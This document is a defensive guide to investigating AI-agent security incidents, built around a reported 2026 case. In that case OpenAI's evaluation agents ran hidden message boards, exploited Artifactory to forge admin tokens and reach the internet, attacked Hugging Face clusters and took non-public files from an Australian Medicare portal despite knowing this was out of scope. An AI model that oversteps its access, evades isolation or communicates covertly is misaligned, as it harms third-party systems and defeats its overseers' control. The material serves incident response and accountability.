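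The number 17,600 is a minimum, because it covers only actions that Hugging Face could recover. The sandbox logs may be missing requests that bypassed the sandbox. The agents also had administrator control of the sandbox, so in principle they could have changed the logs before Hugging Face collected them. Comparing these logs with records from Hugging Face's own systems makes the reconstruction much more trustworthy, at least for actions that appear in both.

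Actions are a weaker guide to motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the evaluation. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Many of the agents could already work out the answers and wanted to know whether the scoring system would accept them. An investigator therefore shouldn't infer an agent's purpose from the files it took, although the agents' motive doesn't change what Hugging Face's systems let them do.

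### What METR and Redwood could examine

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board.

The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from agents whose records mentioned the message board, including some from the first set. To check how complete the collection was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant board activity, but that the collection contained only a little over 90% of it because many transcripts were missing some of the activity. A company can check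 its own logs the same way by picking events from one record and looking for them in another.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 actions whose exact times were known. The estimates are adequate for placing events within a day, but showing that one agent acted a few seconds before another would need better evidence.

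They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. They had little alternative with only six days, but the model made errors. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. One summary of the malicious pull request at Hugging Face did not clearly state that the behaviour was malicious. A second summary suggested that the agent had approval from other agents on the message board and, as far as the agent knew, might have had the repository owner's approval too. An investigator who accepted this second summary would have mistaken an assignment for authorisation.

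GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but say they might have missed some. Using a model from another developer for part of the work would have been a useful check.

The investigation's terms are open to more serious criticism. OpenAI, the company under investigation, set the dates it covered, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from the published report. Those dates excluded the message boards agents had used in May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The agreed questions also left out how far the security compromise went and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication and didn't check its claims.

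They also worried that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they say this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and state that no undisclosed redaction removed anything important to them. They took no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of its models for the analysis, and OpenAI gave them more time and data than it had first agreed to. These points make the report more credible on its subject, the agents' behaviour and reasoning.

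The report is much less useful for settling the disagreement about the clusters, because Wijk and colleagues relied partly on the two companies' timelines for technical details of the attack on Hugging Face. Where their account of the clusters matches one of those timelines, an investigator shouldn't count it as independent confirmation. The clusters' own audit logs would be better evidence.

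## Use the result to classify actions, notify and revoke access

Once the investigator knows what the agent could reach and what it used, the organisation has to decide how to describe the agent's actions, whom to tell, and which access to shut off first. These decisions are easier if the investigator classifies each action separately, because a single run can include harmless work, a breach of instructions and a break-in.

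### Five classes of action

| Class | What the invoice agent might do | Who can remove the access |
|---|---|---|
| Within intended scope | Read an invoice and summarise it | Nobody needs to |
| Granted but outside intended scope | Open a text file in Invoices after the manager told it not to | The firm, by narrowing the permission |
| Within effective authority that nobody had noticed | Log in to payroll with the password an accountant left in that file | The firm, by changing the password |
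| Done with a found credential | Log in with a token that a vendor's employee posted on a forum | The vendor, by revoking the token |
| Done by exploit | Open Payroll through a bug in the file server | The software's maker, with a patch, and the firm, by blocking the route until then |

The investigator first asks whether the people who deployed the agent wanted the action and whether the system's owner had agreed to it. An exploit can meet both conditions. In ExploitGym, the agents' task was to break into target programs that OpenAI had set up for the purpose. On 19 July, agents used a memory flaw to capture a flag, the piece of data that proves a break-in, and OpenAI recorded this as solving the intended challenge.

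If the action fails that test, the investigator traces its route backwards. If the agent had to defeat a control anywhere along the route, the action was done by exploit, even if the last step was an ordinary login. If the route needed no exploit but needed somebody else's credential from outside the environment, the action was done with a found credential. Otherwise the agent was using access its deployers had given it, and the investigator checks whether a list of its permissions would have shown that it could take the action. If so, the action was granted but outside intended scope. If only tracing could reveal that the agent had this ability, the action counts as use of authority that nobody had noticed.

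### Classify four events from 2026

The notes that agents left for one another in Artifactory in May were within effective authority that nobody had noticed. The agents wrote them with the shared credential OpenAI had supplied, but someone reading its settings wouldn't have learned that agents OpenAI meant to isolate could use the files to correspond. Because that correspondence was the effect that mattered, this category fits better than "granted but outside intended scope", which is arguable since the settings presumably included the right to write files.

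The words "nobody had noticed" also need a date, because they stop being accurate once staff know about the access. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the message board around 26 May. On 27 June, responders traced a port sweep, a search for open network services, to an evaluation that was using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. By then some of OpenAI's staff knew about the access, so "granted but outside intended scope" fits later notes better. Staff who let a run continue haven't agreed to everything it does, but their employer can't later claim it didn't know about the access.

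Agents gained administrator rights on 26 June through an exploit. A flaw let them exchange a forged administrator token, which Artifactory should have refused, for a valid one. The two administrator accounts they created soon afterwards also count as results of the exploit, although any administrator can create an account.

When agents used publicly exposed Hugging Face tokens in May, they were using found credentials. Anyone could have copied these tokens, but a person who leaks a token by accident hasn't agreed to let strangers use it. The 14 credentials that an agent found on 10 July need a second label, because the July agents could reach the internet only by exploiting Artifactory, while OpenAI had given the May agents web access. Revoking the 14 credentials would have left that route open, and the agents could have used it to find more.

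The fourth event took place on a portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, where researchers can look up aggregate statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending asked the portal for information that wasn't public and found a way round its refusals, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. It was already 19 June in Australia, so some accounts give that date.

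The agent's access to the non-public files was an exploit. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes a later email in which OpenAI told Services Australia that the model had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, "without a private account or password". The model read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. Services Australia's testers confirmed in September that the vulnerability existed. The evidence that the agent used it comes mainly from OpenAI, which had little reason to invent a break-in by its own model. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later called the breach "not super-sophisticated", but the classification does not depend on how much skill the exploit took.

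The agent also retrieved public statistics during the same visit, which was within its intended scope. Calling the whole visit either "research" or "a hack" would hide part of what happened.

These classes don't measure harm. The Medicare exploit seems to have done little damage. The notes in May required no exploit, but within two weeks they had helped agents share a way to reach the internet.

### Why the class doesn't settle the legal question

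In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a Georgia police sergeant who took money to look up a number plate in a police database. He used his valid login, but his department allowed such searches only for police work. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. The Court held by six votes to three that he hadn't exceeded his access, because he was entitled to obtain that information from the database, whatever his purpose. It said that someone exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders. The Court left open whether only technical barriers can put information off limits, or whether contracts and policies can too, so an agent's working token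 doesn't prove that its access was lawful. The ruling also covers only one American statute about intentional access. It doesn't establish who is responsible for an AI agent's choice, or whether the access broke a contract, a privacy law or the law of another country.

Australian authorities also haven't publicly settled whether the agent's access to the Medicare portal was legal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, didn't answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the federal police hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so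 the lack of an investigation is weak evidence that the access was legal.

The Australian government is considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. If it becomes law, courts may care a great deal whether a company overlooked the access or knew about it and left it in place. The investigator's notes on who noticed the access, and when, could then matter as much as the classification.

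### Was it a failure of identity or of alignment?

People who classify the agents' actions the same way may still disagree about what caused the Hugging Face intrusion. Nicolas Blank, chief technology officer of the consultancy NBConsult, argued in IT-Online that it was as much an identity and access incident as a technical one. He thinks the models' capability affected how they pursued their goal, while identity and access controls determined where they could go. He was commenting on OpenAI's preliminary account, before the company published its full technical report.

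OpenAI concluded in August that the intrusion was as much a failure of alignment as of security. A model is aligned to the extent that it pursues what its developers and users intend. Wijk and colleagues, who focused on the agents' behaviour and reasoning, found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope, so it is hard to blame the attack on misunderstood instructions.

An investigator can test much of Blank's claim by removing links from the authority graph. The claim holds up well inside Hugging Face, because if the connector's credential had worked on only one cluster, the agents would have needed another way into each of the others.

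Removing a link from the graph works less well as a test inside OpenAI's own environment, because it shows only that a known route would have closed, and these agents were good at finding new ones. OpenAI in effect tried this when it rebuilt Artifactory in early July. It removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights. Within three days, agents were reaching the internet through the rebuilt service and had started another message board. Better control of credentials didn't contain them, because they could still create directories and exploit other flaws.

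Investigators can also use the reconstruction to test part of the alignment claim, by checking whether agents with the same access behaved differently. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these ExploitGym experiments, and only about 1,200 used the main message board. If most of the others had the same access to Artifactory, as seems likely, permissions can't explain which agents took part.

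OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the agents' 898 tasks (22%), but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these 198. Agents that had been on the board for a while mostly acted alike. Of 533 agents active there before the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% quickly joined it.

OpenAI also found that the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. If the model had the same access in both conditions, access can't explain the difference. But the surrounding software might also have limited what the model could do, in which case the result supports Blank's view as well.

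The reconstruction can't show why the models behaved this way. OpenAI says its training sometimes rewarded agents for probing their environment, and that the agents behind the July message board trained while the earlier board existed. An outsider would need the training records to check this, and the questions OpenAI agreed with Wijk and colleagues didn't cover it. METR has argued that investigators should find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. It acknowledges this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

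The finding that agents knew they were out of scope depends on their transcripts, but the reconstruction can help by putting events in order. An agent that wrote "this is out of scope" before it attacked a system knew this at the time, but one that wrote it afterwards may have realised only after the attack. The order of events within one transcript should usually be reliable, even where the times are estimates.

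The identity and alignment explanations are compatible, because the intrusion required agents that could reach the systems and would attack them. Which explanation is more useful to an organisation depends on what it controls. Hugging Face can't retrain OpenAI's models, so it has most to learn from the failures of its own credentials and permissions. OpenAI controlled both the models and the environment they ran in, and had reason to fix both.

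### Start the notification list from what was reachable

After an incident, a firm can decide whom to notify by listing the owner of everything the agent could reach, then removing an owner only when the evidence shows that the agent didn't use that access. This is safer than notifying only the people whose data the firm can prove the agent took.

Suppose the invoice agent could use the firm's account key at its sales vendor, which gives access to 900 customer records. The vendor's log shows that the agent opened 15 of them. If the log captures every time anyone opens a record, and covers the whole time window, the firm can cut its list to 15 customers. If the log starts a day after the agent did, the firm has to keep the other 885 on the list. The firm could truthfully say in both cases that it had "no evidence" that the agent opened the other records, but that statement would be very informative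 to customers only in the first case.

Starting with the longer list is safer because a missed warning can do much more harm than an unnecessary one. A customer warned unnecessarily loses some time and may worry for a while, but one who should have been warned and wasn't may go on using a stolen password for months.

The firm should first contact the owners of systems and credentials, because they can revoke access and search logs that the firm can't see. Their findings may allow the firm to shorten the notification list before it writes to individual customers, although the law may set a deadline for notifying them. The firm should also contact the owners of leaked tokens in this first round, because someone whose token was in a public dataset may not know that it leaked and may have used the same password or key elsewhere.

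An early notice can also produce evidence. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, before establishing that its own agents were behind the intrusion, and Hugging Face's reply helped connect the two investigations within the day.

### How long the Medicare notice took

OpenAI was much slower to notify Services Australia. Information Age assembled most of this timeline from almost 100 pages of correspondence about the incident, which the Australian government released on 23 November. The dates are in Australian time.

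| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal's server | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability, and the agency takes the portal offline | 88 |
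| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The government's announcement becomes public in Australia | 97 |

OpenAI didn't know about the access for most of the first 54 days, and found it during a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. Its delay over the next 29 days is harder to defend. Kwon told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before informing people, and that it had since learned to inform them even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

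His original reason isn't absurd, since a vague warning can cause alarm and send people looking for the wrong thing. But Services Australia had the server's logs, which OpenAI couldn't have read however long it waited. When the agency's security staff learned of the incident, they searched their logs to check whether the agent had done only what OpenAI described. The delay of nearly three months made it more likely that some useful records had expired. Kwon also accepted that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, so OpenAI was probably the only party that could have started the process.

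A notice helps only if someone who can act on it reads it. OpenAI emailed a public address for reporting security problems, and the agency's staff saw the message about 36 hours later. They took another four days to confirm the flaw, and the portal stayed online during that time. A company that sends such a notice should get a named person to confirm receipt, and the recipient should consider closing the affected service while it checks the report.

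OpenAI's email notice said that the model could make the server carry out instructions, so the first list of affected parties should have included the owners of everything the server's own account could read or change. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or credentials, which is useful evidence of what it did but doesn't establish what it could have reached. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the government described the portal as standalone and that Albanese said the available evidence showed no broader compromise of the network. If the server had no connection to patient records, Services Australia could reasonably have taken patients off the list.

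OpenAI disclosed less in its public statement in September than in its email. The statement listed aggregate health statistics and internal file names among the information accessed, but didn't mention the program files and settings. An investigator would particularly want to know about the settings, because they often contain passwords.

The list of affected websites was also too short at first. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agents' interactions with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal". By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, at five or more federal and state government websites. According to the timeline released in November, the agent also tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, one of the three sites Marles had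 mentioned. A failed attempt may not require a public announcement, but the site's owner would want to know.

### What Australia plans to change

A separate rapid review by government agencies produced 18 recommendations, which Albanese accepted in full on 10 November. The review's findings have not been published, so outsiders can't compare the recommendations with the evidence behind them.

Albanese said that AI companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. The recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027. Jose's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that they currently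 decide for themselves whether to notify anyone. Both companies told the inquiry they would welcome a legal requirement.

If the reporting period starts when a company finishes its investigation, OpenAI might have met the deadline with the Medicare notice. It would be better to start the period when the company has good reason to think its agent entered somebody else's system. HeadTopics reports that companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. This might make them more willing to send an incomplete notice.

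Sending early notices would take a lot of work for a company with many agents. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. It was using about 7,000 dedicated processors to review about 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents, which cost more than US$500,000 a day.

### Revoke sources before derived tokens

Suppose the firm discovers that its agent has a copy of the login service's signing key and has used it to create an administrator account called helpdesk2. If the manager deletes only that account, the agent can use the key to sign itself a new administrator token and create another account within two minutes. The firm therefore needs to deal first with sources, meaning anything the agent could use to obtain more access, and then with what came from them.

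| Order | What to revoke | Examples | What can go wrong if it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources | Signing keys, refresh tokens, brokers' own credentials, rights to request tokens | The agent replaces whatever else the firm revokes |
| 2 | Derived tokens and sessions | Access tokens, logged-in sessions, devices that have joined a private network | The agent carries on until they expire |
| 3 | Accounts the agent created | Guest accounts, service accounts | The agent comes back under a name that looks legitimate |
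| 4 | Other artifacts | Scripts, packages, workflows, notes that contain keys | Another system runs them, or another agent uses what they contain |

Some items belong in more than one row. The agent created helpdesk2, but helpdesk2 is an administrator account that can create other accounts, so the manager should disable it along with the sources. Disabling an account preserves its history better than deleting it.

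To revoke a signing key, the firm has to create a new key and make every service stop trusting the old one. Tokens that the agent forged with the old key will still work on any service that trusts it. Once services stop trusting the old key, they will also reject genuine tokens signed with it, and employees may have to log in again. Trusting both keys for a day could avoid this disruption, but it would give the agent another day to use the stolen key.

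Revoking a source of access doesn't always cancel the access already obtained from it. Cancelling a key like the one stolen from Hugging Face's private network stops new devices from joining, but somebody still has to remove the devices that joined earlier. Some derived tokens also last a long time, like the anonymous one-year tokens that agents obtained from Artifactory in July.

### The access agents regained on 19 July

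Agents can regain access if the source of that access survives. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents regained administrator access by using signing-key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache. They then gained control of the surrounding cluster and read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stored passwords and keys.

OpenAI had dealt with an earlier compromise of Artifactory on 5 July, but its report records no alert between the theft of the signing key on 13 July and the alert of 19 July. Its staff probably didn't know during those six days that there was a key to replace, so this wasn't a case of revoking things in the wrong order. It still shows why responders should replace a signing key before cleaning up the files that contain it. OpenAI's investigation found that agents had also sent an Artifactory signing key to an outside site. If staff had cleaned the cache but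 let Artifactory go on trusting that key, anyone with the outside copy could have forged another administrator token. Replacing the key would have made every copy useless for forging tokens, including any that staff hadn't found.

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for the message board, and shut down six pods. They also closed the routes agents had used to run code in Artifactory and take over the cluster. OpenAI lists these steps together, so their order isn't clear. Removing the accounts would have achieved little by itself, because an agent with a trusted signing key could have created another.

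OpenAI then blocked its research workloads from using Artifactory at all and began a full rebuild of the compromised cluster, its database and its storage. Rebuilding is expensive, but it is often safer after an agent has had administrator control, because the agent may have made changes that nobody has found. The work may be wasted if the rebuilt system imports the old signing keys, accounts or cached files.

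The 956 secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A firm should replace credentials like these early, even if the agent doesn't appear to have used them, because responders depend on the tool to check whether revocation has worked.

### Who can revoke what, and how fast

Unlike its victims, the company running the agent can stop it. OpenAI began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July. Once the runs have stopped, responders have more time to save records and find every source, although scripts and packages the agents left behind may keep working.

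A victim can revoke the access it knows about at once or wait until it has found all of it. Waiting can make sense against a human intruder who would notice a partial response and hide. Waiting is riskier against agents that can reach most of a company's clusters in an evening. A victim would usually do better to cut off the most powerful sources of access immediately, then look for what remains.

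Notifying the owner of a found credential is part of containment, because delay leaves the credential working for anyone else who has a copy. The notice should identify the credential without printing it in full, state when the agent used it, and list any tokens or accounts the agent is known to have created with it.

Finally, the investigator removes the revoked links from the authority graph and reruns the program, this time starting from everything the agent had collected by the end of the incident. The firm should address any route that still reaches an important resource before it restarts the agent. It should also try the old credentials on its own systems to confirm that they fail, and keep watching for attempts to use them. If somebody tries a revoked token a week later, a copy still exists, and the firm should check what else was stored with it.
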